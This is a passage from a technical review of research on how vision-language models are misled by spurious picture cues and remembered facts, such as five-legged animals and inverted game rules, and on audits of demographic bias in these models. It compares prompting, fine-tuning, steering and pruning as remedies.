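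Some of the gains are probably inflated. The anchors are GPT-4o's own past errors, so any prompt that changes its answers will correct some of those errors. Llama's 23-point gain on the synthetic pictures starts from a baseline of 29.8%, but in the comparison of 15 models it scored 42.6% on the same set with no special prompt. Measured from 42.6%, the gain is about 10 points.

The warning might also have led the models to avoid the most obvious answer, which helps when that answer is always wrong. Their steady scores on ordinary questions suggest that they did not do this indiscriminately. A stricter test would include pictures in which the umbrella does appear with rain, so the obvious answer is correct.

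### Training on some cues and testing on others

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on some of the correlations and tested them on others.

| Fine-tuned on | Unseen anchors: Llama-3.2-11B | Unseen anchors: Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary questions: Llama-3.2-11B | Ordinary questions: Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
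| Anchors | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic pictures with the cue | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Training on synthetic pictures roughly doubled accuracy on the unseen anchors. Training on ordinary questions had little effect, so practice with the question format doesn't explain the gain. The improvement also carried over to the original pictures. But each test set had only about 25 anchors, so the exact figures are uncertain.

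The training also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to look past dominant cues in general, and that some of their earlier accuracy on ordinary questions had depended on such cues. However, as with RIO-Bench's mixed training, the models may only have learned to reject the tempting answer, which was wrong in every synthetic training picture. That rule would also work on unseen misleading pictures but would lower accuracy on ordinary ones. Adding ordinary questions to the training data reduced the drop to 7 to 9 points, but it also reduced the gain on misleading pictures.

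The warning brought the same two models to about 50% on the full set of anchors without this loss. Fine-tuning works much better on misleading pictures, but the warning might be the better choice for a developer whose users mostly send ordinary ones.

### Telling the model which cue to distrust

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) also tested prompts that named the cue, whereas the warning in SpuriVerse left the model to find it. The method searches real photos for cues to a given object. GPT-4 lists things that often appear alongside the object, such as a road near a fire hydrant, and an object detector ranks photos by how clearly each thing is present. The VLM then answers yes or no to whether the object is there.

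Hosseini and colleagues measure two effects. When the object is present, they compare how often the model finds it with and without the cue. Llama-3.2-11B recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. When the object is absent, they compare how often the model wrongly says it is there. Among photos with no hydrant, Llama made this mistake seven times as often on street scenes as on random photos.

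These are different photos, not edited copies, so a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or worse lit. The method also reports only the cue with the largest effect for each object, which inflates the average. On a set of photos chosen for strong spurious cues, Qwen2-VL-7B's recognition gap was 5.9 points, while picking the largest gap from 16 random rankings gave 5.3. The evidence is stronger on COCO, a large collection of everyday photos, where the two gaps were 15.2 and 8.7 points.

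Newer models still have the weakness. Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026, wrongly reported an absent object in 6.8% of COCO photos containing the cue and in 0.3% of those without it. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) found that some newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL, can be much more susceptible to spurious context than older ones such as LLaVA-NeXT. Making models larger doesn't remove the weakness either, at least for models that match images with captions. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 such models and found that increasing size alone raised average accuracy on a standard test by 2.6% but lowered accuracy on the hardest combinations of car and background by 4.2%.

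Hosseini and colleagues tried their prompts on three older models. The general warning told the model to describe all the objects, look for details that confirm they are there, and be "mindful of misleading background features". A longer version added a list of possible cues. Another prompt named only the strongest cue and explained that it doesn't settle whether the object is there. For comparison, they also told the model to describe the picture before answering, but gave no warning. In the table, "false yes" is the rate of wrong yes answers on photos with the cue but no object, and "found" is the recognition rate on photos with the object but little or no sign of the cue.

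| Prompt | Qwen2-VL-7B: false yes | Found | Llama-3.2-11B: false yes | Found | LLaVA-1.6-7B: false yes | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 9.5% | 91.9% | 11.0% | 84.7% | 12.5% | 85.2% |
| General warning | 16.4% | 89.3% | 15.1% | 87.0% | 24.6% | 91.2% |
| Warning with list of cues | 5.5% | 85.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% | 11.1% | 81.2% |
| Strongest cue named | 4.8% | 88.9% | 10.3% | 85.6% | 9.5% | 82.7% |
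| Description first, no warning | 4.0% | 82.3% | 7.6% | 84.4% | 5.6% | 72.0% |

The general warning made all three models more likely to report an object that wasn't there, and nearly doubled LLaVA's rate of false reports. Adding the list of cues to the same wording sharply reduced false reports, but much of the change came from models answering "no" more often, whether or not the object was there. Llama's false reports fell by two thirds compared with the general warning, but it also missed more than a quarter of the objects it had recognised before.

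Naming only the strongest cue halved Qwen2-VL's false reports and had a smaller effect on the other two models. For every model, the gap between the recognition rate and the false-yes rate was less than two points wider than with the plain question. This comparison is rough because the two rates come from different sets of photos, but it suggests that naming the cue did little to help the models tell the object from its usual surroundings. The models also still reported absent objects several times more often when the cue was present than when it wasn't.

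A general warning helped Llama-3.2-11B in SpuriVerse but hurt it in SpurLens. SpuriVerse used multiple-choice questions and told the model to describe suspicious features before answering. SpurLens used yes-or-no questions and told the model to describe everything and look for confirming details, which may have encouraged it to find what the question mentioned.

Hosseini and colleagues argue that prompts fail because the bias is already in the vision encoder. They trained simple classifiers on the output of Qwen2-VL's encoder and found an average gap about as large as the full model's. This is weak evidence, because the two sets of gaps had a correlation of only 0.25 across objects, and a classifier trained on natural photos can itself learn the link between hydrants and roads. As with pasted words, a cue can also be present in the encoder's vectors without affecting the model's answer.

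*MM-SpuBench* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, tested a hint that was more specific than a general warning but didn't name the exact cue. It contains 2,400 questions about pictures that CLIP had misclassified, and sorts the likely causes of the errors into nine types, such as background, texture, colour and viewing angle. In one condition, the prompt told the model the type and asked it to reason about which features were essential. This raised accuracy on three commercial models and lowered it on three others. Claude 3 Opus gained the most, going from 77.2% to 81.7%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 58.1% to 47.9%. Because the prompt always combined the hint with the request to reason, the results don't show which of them changed accuracy.

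### Choosing between shape and texture

Prompts have had a more consistent effect where a picture supports two answers and the instruction says which kind of evidence to use. Researchers create such pictures by taking the outline of one object and covering it with the surface of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. The result is called a cue-conflict image. A model that answers "cat" has gone by shape, and one that answers "elephant" has gone by texture. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

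shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

If a model names the shape in 600 pictures, the texture in 300 and something else in 300, its shape bias is 600/900, or 67%. Shape bias leaves out the 300 other answers, so researchers also report accuracy, which here means the share of pictures for which the model named either the shape or the texture.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of VLMs on 1,200 of these images. With a neutral question and 16 answer options, most models had a shape bias between 53% and 74%, compared with 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The researchers then replaced the neutral question with "Identify the primary shape in the image" or "Identify the primary texture in the image". The texture version usually shifted the answers more, because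 the neutral question already produced mostly shape answers.

The researchers also had a language model write new prompts and refine them according to the results. On InternVL-Chat 1.1, prompts could move the shape bias from 68% under the neutral question down to 49% or up to 72%, with little effect on accuracy. The researchers reported results on the same images they had used to optimise the prompts, so the range may be narrower on new images. Prompts had less effect when the researchers blended the coarse features of one picture with the fine detail of another. The best prompts then moved the balance between the two cues by only 2 to 4 points from neutral.

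People can't fully switch cues on request either. In an earlier experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, participants who had to identify the texture and ignore the shape still had a shape bias of about 70%, down from 96%. That drop of about 26 points compares with 19 for InternVL. The comparison is loose because the models' prompts didn't tell them to ignore anything, but it doesn't make their response to instructions look unusually weak.

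Prompting appears to have a weak effect compared with editing the images. Cutting the images into small patches and shuffling them, which destroys shape but keeps texture, lowered InternVL's shape bias to 6%. Adding visual noise, which hides texture, raised it to 92%. Prompts moved the bias across about a quarter of that range, although the image edits also made the model less accurate.

Later work disputes what shape bias measures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that the textures in these images sometimes carry over outlines from the objects they came from. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raised the shape bias score even though the object's shape stayed the same. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) concluded that VLMs rely more on texture than on shape,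 the reverse of what Gavrikov and colleagues found. These objections matter more for absolute scores than for a comparison of two prompts on the same images, because any flaw in the images is present under both prompts.

### Why naming a cue sometimes helps

The contrast may arise because a shape or texture prompt requires the model to choose between two interpretations it already has, while a general warning requires it to work out which feature is misleading. The data support parts of this explanation.

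Information about both shape and texture seems to reach the language component, since VLMs often gave different answers from their own encoders used alone, and prompts could shift decisions towards either cue. But Gavrikov and colleagues found that three models assigned nearly all the probability to a single cue when answering. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable options in only 17.7% of cases. This may be why most answers stay the same when the prompt changes.

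A model can have difficulty using a named cue even when it is clearly visible. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) adapts the Stroop test from psychology, in which the word "blue" might appear in red ink. The researchers scored each image against statements about the word and the ink colour. They found a consistent bias towards the word across model designs and visual conditions.

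The prompts also differ in whether they name the evidence to use or the cue to avoid. "Identify the texture" names the evidence to use, and either answer counts as accurate. Naming the strongest cue in SpurLens tells the model what not to rely on, but the model still has to determine whether the hydrant is there. Prompts that name the evidence to use have also had some success with misleading objects. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) inserted extra objects into photos while leaving the main object unchanged. Accuracy fell most when the additions suggested a different class, such as a bird cage beside a vehicle. Accuracy was also lower when a larger share of the features in a model's written reasoning belonged to the inserted objects. A prompt to reason from the main object's features reduced reliance on the inserted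 objects and improved accuracy. It also helped on photos of birds against misleading backgrounds.

A model may identify the relevant evidence and still be misled by the rest. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added up to five irrelevant images to questions about a single image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked out the relevant image 82% to 99% of the time across five benchmarks. Yet five extra images lowered its accuracy by 13.1 points, and naming the relevant image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of those points. Accuracy recovered fully when the model had chosen the right image and the researchers then removed the others. Finding the relevant image was only a small part of the problem for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but a larger part for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which chose it only 26% to 34% of the time.

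Most of the harm came from what the extra images showed. Across the three models tested, five plain black images of the same size lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, while real ones lowered it by 13.3. In Qwen2.5-VL, the researchers blocked the text positions from attending to the irrelevant images in layers 9 to 17. This corrected 47% of the errors those images had caused and made 5% of the previously correct answers wrong. The irrelevant images had therefore affected the answer partly by changing the model's vectors for the text, including the question.

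Huynh and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to give the same answer probabilities with the extra images as without them. With five extra images, accuracy rose by an average of 16 points on a strict measure that requires the right answer under every ordering of the options. The gain was similar when the prompt named the relevant image. Performance on single images held up.

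## Pictures that contradict what the model has learned

A model that has learned that dogs have four legs may answer "four" even when the dog in the photo has five. The misleading cue is a remembered fact stored in the model's weights, not in the picture, so a prompt can't refer to it as it can to a word pasted onto the image. Researchers measure reliance on such facts with counterfactual images, which are altered in one respect so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. The bias rate is the share of responses that give this familiar answer.

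### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built VLMBias, a benchmark of images that contradict what models have learned. They used an image generator to add one leg to each of 91 animals, producing 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds. Other images show an Adidas shoe with four stripes instead of three, a flag with an extra star, a chessboard with a missing piece or a Sudoku grid with an extra row. The benchmark also has optical illusions redrawn so that the well-known answer is false, and grids in which one cell breaks the pattern of its neighbours. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

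The main test covered o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all of which newer models have since replaced. They answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05% and their bias rate averaged 75.70%. They did worst on the animals, with 2.12% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave the normal number of legs every time.

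The 17.05% includes the optical illusions, where half the pictures are unaltered and guessing "yes" or "no" scores 50%. Accuracy averaged 11.4% over the other six tasks. The perfect scores on unaltered pictures don't show that the models can count, because the remembered number is the right answer for those pictures.

People who saw each altered animal picture for two seconds counted the legs correctly 93.75% of the time. With only a fifth of a second, people were correct 50% of the time and gave the familiar answer 34% of the time. Vo and colleagues ran this comparison only on the animals. The models' errors on some other tasks, such as counting the lines of a Go board, may come more from the difficulty of counting than from what the models have learned.

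### Telling the model to answer from the picture

Vo and colleagues tried an instruction that began "Do not assume from prior knowledge" and told the model to rely only on what it could see in the picture. In a separate test, they asked the model to double-check its answer. They also removed the background, for example by cropping an animal picture to its legs, and asked the original question again.

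| Model | Original question | Answer only from what is visible | Double-check | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02% | 19.72% | 20.22% | 40.73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16.59% | 19.29% | 20.86% | 42.54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.88% | 14.38% | 16.00% | 39.65% |
| o3 | 18.50% | 18.94% | 21.02% | 35.25% |
| o4-mini | 20.25% | 22.25% | 20.61% | 32.54% |
| Mean | 17.05% | 18.92% | 19.75% | 38.14% |

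The instruction raised average accuracy by 1.87 points and double-checking by 2.70, while removing the background raised it by 21.09. More specific directions did no better. Accuracy on the animals rose from 2.12% to 2.80% with a prompt to locate each leg and count them one by one.

Removing the background makes the subject harder to recognise, which should weaken the influence of the remembered fact. But it can also make the task easier by leaving less to search through. The bias rate fell by about 40 points, from 75.70% to 35.12%, while correct answers rose by only about half as much. Answers that were neither correct nor familiar rose from about 7% to 27%.

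One small change of wording did help two models substantially. Molmo-7B and Molmo-72B can point to objects by giving their coordinates before counting them, and their training tied this behaviour to certain phrasings. When the prompt was "How many legs does this animal have?" or its equivalent in the other tasks, they pointed 39% of the time and scored 29.5%. When it was "Count the legs of this animal", they pointed 63% of the time and scored 45.3%. The same change added only 1.2 points for the five general-purpose models. A prompt can therefore help by triggering a procedure that makes the model inspect the picture, but only if the model has already learned that procedure.

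The same limit appeared when o4-mini had tools for zooming and cropping. It used them on only 30% of questions, and its accuracy rose from 23.2% to 25.1%. It scored 51.6% on the questions where it used them, although those may have been easier.

### Ruling out the familiar answer

Vo and colleagues also showed two models some examples before asking about the altered animals. Each prompt included a picture of a normal four-legged animal and one of a five-legged animal, both correctly labeled. A second version stated that someone had verified the labels. A third added a hint to the question: "This is an animal with an unusual number of legs."

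Every answer is correct, familiar but wrong, or wrong in some other way, so

accuracy + bias rate + other errors = 100%.

The last column for each model in the table follows from this sum.

| Prompt | o4-mini: correct | Familiar | Other errors | GPT-4.1: correct | Familiar | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.18% | 97.25% | 2.57% | 9.52% | 79.67% | 10.81% |
| Two examples | 1.84% | 80.51% | 17.65% | 25.27% | 70.70% | 4.03% |
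| Examples with verified labels | 2.57% | 77.94% | 19.49% | 23.81% | 72.53% | 3.66% |
| Verified labels and hint | 8.30% | 13.04% | 78.66% | 60.81% | 30.40% | 8.79% |

With the hint and examples, o4-mini almost stopped giving the familiar answer. Its bias rate fell by 84 points, but its accuracy rose by only 8, and nearly four fifths of its answers were now other wrong numbers. The model could learn from the hint that "four" was wrong for a dog and avoid that answer without getting any more information from the picture. Judged by the bias rate alone, this would look like a large success.

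Some of o4-mini's written replies also described the examples' labels as possibly wrong. This suggests that it treated the evidence as a mistake to correct, but a few replies can't show how often that happened.

GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, but this doesn't establish that it counted the legs. The altered animal in the examples has five legs, as do 74.7% of the test animals, so a model could score 74.7% by always answering "five", without using the image. It could score 100% by adding one to the animal's normal number of legs. To rule out these strategies, researchers would need to give the same hint with normal animals, or with animals that had lost a leg or gained several.

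### Leg counts inside a small model

Vo and colleagues tested whether information about the extra leg is lost before the model answers. They trained linear probes on LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small VLM whose language component has half a billion parameters, to distinguish four-legged mammals from five-legged ones in generated pictures. Of the 6,594 pictures, they held back 696 for testing.

| Source of the answer | Animals | Plain rectangles |
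|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the projection | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the last language-model layer | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The full model's own answer | 49.71% | 65.52% |
| Guessing | 50.00% | 50.00% |

The encoder's output distinguished the two kinds of animal picture well, but the full model did no better than guessing. It answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language component overrides what the encoder detects.

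The probe supports part of that conclusion, because the difference between the pictures was still easy to detect in the last layer, so the model had not erased it. But the probe averages the vectors over many positions, while the answer comes from one, and the information may never have reached that position in a usable form. Because an image generator added the extra legs, the probe could also have learned to recognise traces of editing as well as the number of legs.

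The small model told four rectangles from five only 65.52% of the time, even though it had no familiar number to fall back on. Because it was poor at counting even without a conflict, its results can't show how much of the failure in a much larger model comes from remembered facts. Patching studies of conflicts between a picture and a prior can test more directly which activations decide the answer.

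### The same board under opposite rules

A counterfactual image requires a model both to notice an unusual detail and to report it despite what it has learned. Alam's VLM-Fix benchmark (April 2026) separates these two requirements by keeping the picture the same and changing the rule. It contains 300 finished boards for each of four games: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes. The prompt states either the normal rule, for example that three in a row wins, or its inverse, that three in a row loses, and the model has to name the winner or the loser. The inverted rule works as an instruction to set the familiar one aside.

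Fourteen models that answered directly averaged 67.1% accuracy under normal rules and 52.5% under inverted ones. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. If the models had always applied the normal rule, their average accuracy under inverted rules would have been 32.9% (100 − 67.1). So they did respond to the inverted rule, but not reliably.

The models also differed widely. Molmo2-4B scored 63.3% under normal rules and 34.1% under inverted ones, close to the 36.7% it would have scored if it had ignored the inversion completely. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% under normal rules and 76.4% under inverted ones, so it mostly followed the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that did better under inverted rules, scoring 71.7% compared with 66.8% under normal ones.

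Alam next replaced "winner" and "loser" with two made-up labels, KAP and POM. In Reversi, for example, the prompt might state that the player with fewer pieces is KAP, then ask who is KAP. Average accuracy was 65.4% for the normal assignment and 63.1% for the inverted one, a gap of 2.3 points instead of 14.6. When Alam added an explanation that KAP means a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one, the gap widened again to 12.7 points, although the board and the rule were the same.

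The models could therefore apply the inverted rule to the board when the rule's wording had no familiar meaning. When the labels stood for a good and a bad result, the learned link between having more pieces and winning interfered again, even though the word "winner" never appeared. Because the model has never learned who should be KAP, the made-up labels remove the conflict rather than help the model override what it has learned.

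Much of the problem arises without a picture. When Alam gave the models the board as text, they scored 69.2% under normal rules and 58.6% under inverted ones. The score fell by more than ten points with no image, so the vision encoder can't be the only cause.

Alam also tried similar changes on four VLMBias tasks: animals, logos, flags and game boards. One change turned the picture upside down. Another asked for the number of "ITEMs" and defined an ITEM as one visible leg, or one of whatever else was being counted. Together they raised average accuracy from 11.6% to 20.7% and lowered the bias rate from 76.7% to 58.9%, and all 14 models improved. The biggest improvement was on animals, where accuracy rose from 3.6% to 22.2%. In the animal example, the new prompt also replaced "this animal" with "this image" and added the word "visible", so the made-up term may not account for all of the improvement.

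### Reasoning and prompt order

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy on VLM-Fix to 85.0% under normal rules and 74.1% under inverted ones. The average gap narrowed only from 14.6 to 10.9 points, but it narrowed for some models and widened for others.

| Model | Direct: normal rule | Direct: inverted rule | Reasoning: normal rule | Reasoning: inverted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
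| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 76.4% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.8% | 71.7% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.4% | 57.6% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| Molmo2-4B | 63.3% | 34.1% | 75.2% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.1% | 41.8% | 72.3% | 32.2% |

The three strongest models in the table followed the inverted rule almost perfectly when they used reasoning, which is one of the clearest cases of an instruction overcoming a learned habit. GPT-5.2 got nearly a quarter of these questions wrong when it answered without reasoning, so it could understand the instruction but needed intermediate steps to apply it reliably.

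With reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved under normal rules but got worse under inverted ones, widening its gap from 21 to 40 points. Reasoning probably helped it read the board, after which it still applied the familiar rule. The describe-first prompt in RIO-Bench also helped some models and hurt others, so one model's result does not reliably predict another's. Adding made-up labels to reasoning closed most of the remaining gap, with the 14 models averaging 84.8% and 84.1% under the two sets of rules.

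Prompt order mattered less when the models reasoned step by step. When the ten open models answered directly, putting the text before the image widened the gap between their accuracy under normal and inverted rules. Most of the widening came from accuracy under normal rules, which rose from 60.2% to 66.2%, while accuracy under inverted rules fell from 47.0% to 44.8%. With step-by-step reasoning, the gap was 15.8 points with the image first and 14.3 with the text first.

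### Training on one rule or both

Alam also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, either by showing them correct answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for producing correct answers. Each of the three training sets had 8,192 examples. One contained only normal rules, another contained only inverted rules, and the third contained both normal and inverted rules for tic-tac-toe and Reversi.

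Models trained on a single rule improved on new boards under that rule but fell below their original accuracy under the opposite one, even though the prompt always stated which rule applied. Since the training examples never required a model to check the rule, it could learn to answer without doing so. Accuracy under the opposite rule fell less with reinforcement learning than with training on correct answers.

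Training on both rules improved accuracy under both, and the improvement extended to Connect Four and Dots and Boxes, which the models had not seen in training. The correct answer for the same board depended on the prompt, so the models could not succeed by giving the same answer regardless of the prompt. RIO-Bench applied the same principle by mixing questions about objects with questions about writing in training.

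Training on leg counts transferred less well. Alam trained the two models on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals, then tested them on VLMBias, where both had scored 0% on the animal task before training. Training on correct answers raised the 3B model to 34.6% and the 7B model to 21.8%, while reinforcement learning raised them to 23.1% and 22.2%. Gains on the other VLMBias tasks were smaller and less consistent. The models got better at counting unusual numbers of legs but did not learn a general rule to rely on the picture instead of memory.

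### Steering the last layers

Alam's steering experiment shows that the familiar answer can still be changed late in the model. For each board, a small classifier predicted which combination of rule and answer applied. Alam then moved the model's activations in one of its last 12 layers towards those from a matching example of the same game. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this raised accuracy most in Reversi and Dots and Boxes, and only a little in Connect Four, where the classifier was less reliable.

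The gains depend partly on the classifier. If it predicts the right answer, the matching example already contains activations that lead to that answer, so the gains don't show that steering taught the model to apply the inverted rule. The same limit applies to the VLMBias animals. The original models almost never recognised three-legged birds, so Alam had to take the activations from versions trained on leg counting. Steering towards these activations improved the Qwen models most clearly.

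### Newer models

Newer models score higher on VLMBias, but the improvement is uneven. GPT-5 reached 30.72% over all seven tasks and Grok-4 reached 17.71%. Much of GPT-5's gain came from counting chess pieces, where it scored 84.72%, compared with only 4.76% on the animals. In the most recent results, on Alam's four tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 20.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.9%. These scores aren't comparable to the 17.05% average, which includes easier tasks. The five models from Vo and colleagues' main test averaged about 5% on the same four tasks.

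*Seeing What Is Actually There*, a benchmark from July 2026, found the same pattern in other altered pictures. GPT-5 answered 15.1% of the counterfactual counting questions correctly and gave the familiar answer to 84.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 19.5% correctly and Qwen3-VL-8B 14.8%. Accuracy depended heavily on the subject, though. GPT-5 scored 85.1% on altered industrial pictures and 31.5% on medical ones.

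*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models. It first came out in May 2026 and now covers models from that summer. The benchmark has 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures across 379 subjects, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. It mostly uses small numbers so that errors are less likely to come from difficulty in counting. The model chooses among four numbers, including the right answer and the familiar one.

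Across 16 models, accuracy averaged 91.6% on normal pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, respectively. The models gave the familiar answer to 39.1% of the altered pictures, which accounts for about three quarters of their errors on those pictures. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, was the most accurate on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), scored higher on altered pictures than both commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers switched off reasoning for these tests, so the models may score higher with it on.

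These scores are far above those on VLMBias, but the tests differ too much for the gap to measure progress. CounterCount offers answer options, includes larger changes and has fewer high counts. It also includes pictures with missing parts, which proved harder than pictures with extra ones. Models gave the familiar answer for about 65% of pictures with something removed, such as a dog's leg, compared with 22% to 36% of pictures with something added.

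Larger models usually did better than smaller ones in the same family, except in Gemma-3. Vo and colleagues had found the opposite in two families of older open models, where the larger versions had higher bias rates. Increasing model size alone is therefore not a reliable fix.

### A warning that the picture may be unusual

Alzahrani and colleagues warned the model that some images had been altered and might show unrealistic numbers, then told it to "Count only what you actually see." They compared this instruction with three other changes.

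| Change | Models | Accuracy on altered pictures | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and instruction | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Blurring everything except the parts to count | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Reasoning before answering | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |
| Increasing attention to the parts to count | 14 | +3.3 points | −4.0 points |

The instruction brought average accuracy to 53.8%, so most errors remained. But it appears to have made the models use the picture at least slightly more. The bias rate fell by 4.8 points, and nearly all of that fall became correct answers. Only about a third would have if the models had merely avoided the familiar number and chosen at random among the other three. Accuracy on normal pictures hardly changed, so the models did not start giving unusual answers to everything. By contrast, the hint that Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini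 led it to drop the familiar answer without finding the right one.

The gain was also more than twice that from the visible-only instruction in VLMBias. The explicit warning may explain some of the gap, but the models, pictures and answer formats also differed.

Accuracy rose when blurring made the animal harder to recognise but left its ears or legs sharp. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general term, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference. This is some evidence that models give the familiar number because they recognise the subject in the picture, as Alzahrani and colleagues infer. Vo and colleagues, however, found that adding the subject's name to the question lowered average accuracy by 4.75 points for the two models they tested. Most of o4-mini's loss came from chess pieces, and neither model's accuracy on animals changed.

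The attention experiment tested whether the models made too little use of the relevant part of the picture. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, it gave that part 35.2% more attention than when it answered wrongly. The researchers then added log α, with α set to 2 or 3, to that part's attention scores in selected components of the model. This multiplies the part's weight by α before the model rescales all the weights to sum to one. In some settings, they also hid the rest of the image.

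All 14 open models improved, which suggests they had received useful visual information without fully using it. But the researchers marked the relevant parts by hand and chose the best of 12 settings for each model after seeing the results. Even with that help, the average gain was smaller than the gain from the written instruction.

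## Audits of demographic bias and of prompts meant to remove it

When a model counts the legs of a five-legged dog, researchers can mark its answer right or wrong. Many questions about people can't be marked this way, because nobody can tell from a portrait whether someone is greedy or able to lead. To audit a model for demographic bias, researchers therefore ask it the same question about photos of people who differ in apparent gender or race and measure how much its answers differ between groups.

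Suppose a model is shown photos of people and asked, "Does this person have the ability to lead?" It gives "yes" an average probability of 65% for men and 55% for women, a gap of 10 points. An instruction not to consider gender then lowers every probability by 20 points, so the averages become 45% and 35%. The model is now less likely to answer "yes" for both groups, but the gap is still 10 points, so gender affects its answers as much as before.

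### Real photos and edited faces

Comparing a model's responses to photos of men and women can mislead if the photos also differ in other ways. If more of the men wear suits, a model that favours suits will seem to favour men. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (Girrbach et al., 2024) reduced this problem by using 5,000 real photos, balanced by gender, and leaving out any that seemed to reveal the person's job. Clothing and backgrounds could still differ between the groups.

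Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, controlled the photos more tightly. They used an image editor to change only the face in 48 photos of people in six occupations, making ten versions of each photo to cover five races and two genders. The edits could slightly change hair or apparent age, but the clothes, pose and background stayed nearly the same.

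The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still treated the versions differently. They tended to pick the man when they had to pick which of two versions earned more, and the woman when they had to pick which person a user would feel more comfortable approaching. Gemini's salary estimates varied less by gender on these edited photos than on an older set of uncontrolled photos. This suggests that part of the apparent gender bias in the older set came from something other than the face, although the two sets also differed in other ways.

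### Prompts, training and pruning compared

Girrbach and colleagues tested 22 open VLMs on 20 personality traits, 21 work skills and 40 occupations. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each one, and the researchers compared the average probability of "yes" for men and women. The models tended to link negative traits such as "arrogant" with men and most skills with women. Where they showed bias about occupations, it largely followed the gender balance of the US workforce.

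The researchers then tried to remove the bias from five of the models:

- **Instruction:** They added one of three sentences to the prompt, such as a request not to base judgements on race, gender, age or body type.
- **Prompt tuning:** They trained 20 vectors and inserted them at the start of the input. These work somewhat like an instruction but don't correspond to words, and the model's own weights stay fixed.
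- **Pruning:** They removed the parts of the language component that mattered most for bias and least for general performance.
- **Fine-tuning:** They trained either all the weights in the language component's layers or a LoRA.

The table's first three columns show the share of traits, skills and occupations on which men and women received significantly different answers. The other columns show the relative change in score on four general benchmarks. All figures are averages over the five models.

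| Method | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench | MME | MMMU | SEED-Bench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 48% | 56% | – | – | – | – |
| Instruction | 80% | 40% | 41% | −11% | −3% | −11% | −4% |
| Prompt tuning | 14% | 2% | 15% | −59% | −57% | −2% | −22% |
| Pruning 10% | 54% | 40% | 33% | −35% | −17% | −32% | −19% |
| Pruning 50% | 42% | 28% | 31% | −92% | −51% | −58% | −73% |
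| Full fine-tuning | 38% | 18% | 29% | −24% | −17% | +23% | −14% |
| LoRA | 56% | 22% | 38% | −10% | −14% | +2% | −5% |

The instruction did little to reduce bias about personality traits but was nearly as effective as LoRA on occupations. It lowered performance by about 7% on average over the four benchmarks. LoRA lowered it by the same amount but removed more bias. A developer can limit the loss from either method by using it only for questions about people.

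Prompt tuning removed the most bias but badly damaged the models. Girrbach and colleagues recommend fine-tuning as the best compromise, though its effect depended on the model. Fine-tuning halved the bias on traits and almost eliminated it on skills and occupations in InternVL2-8B, the most biased of the five models, but increased the bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased.

These scores count significant gaps and ignore their size. For each question, the researchers computed

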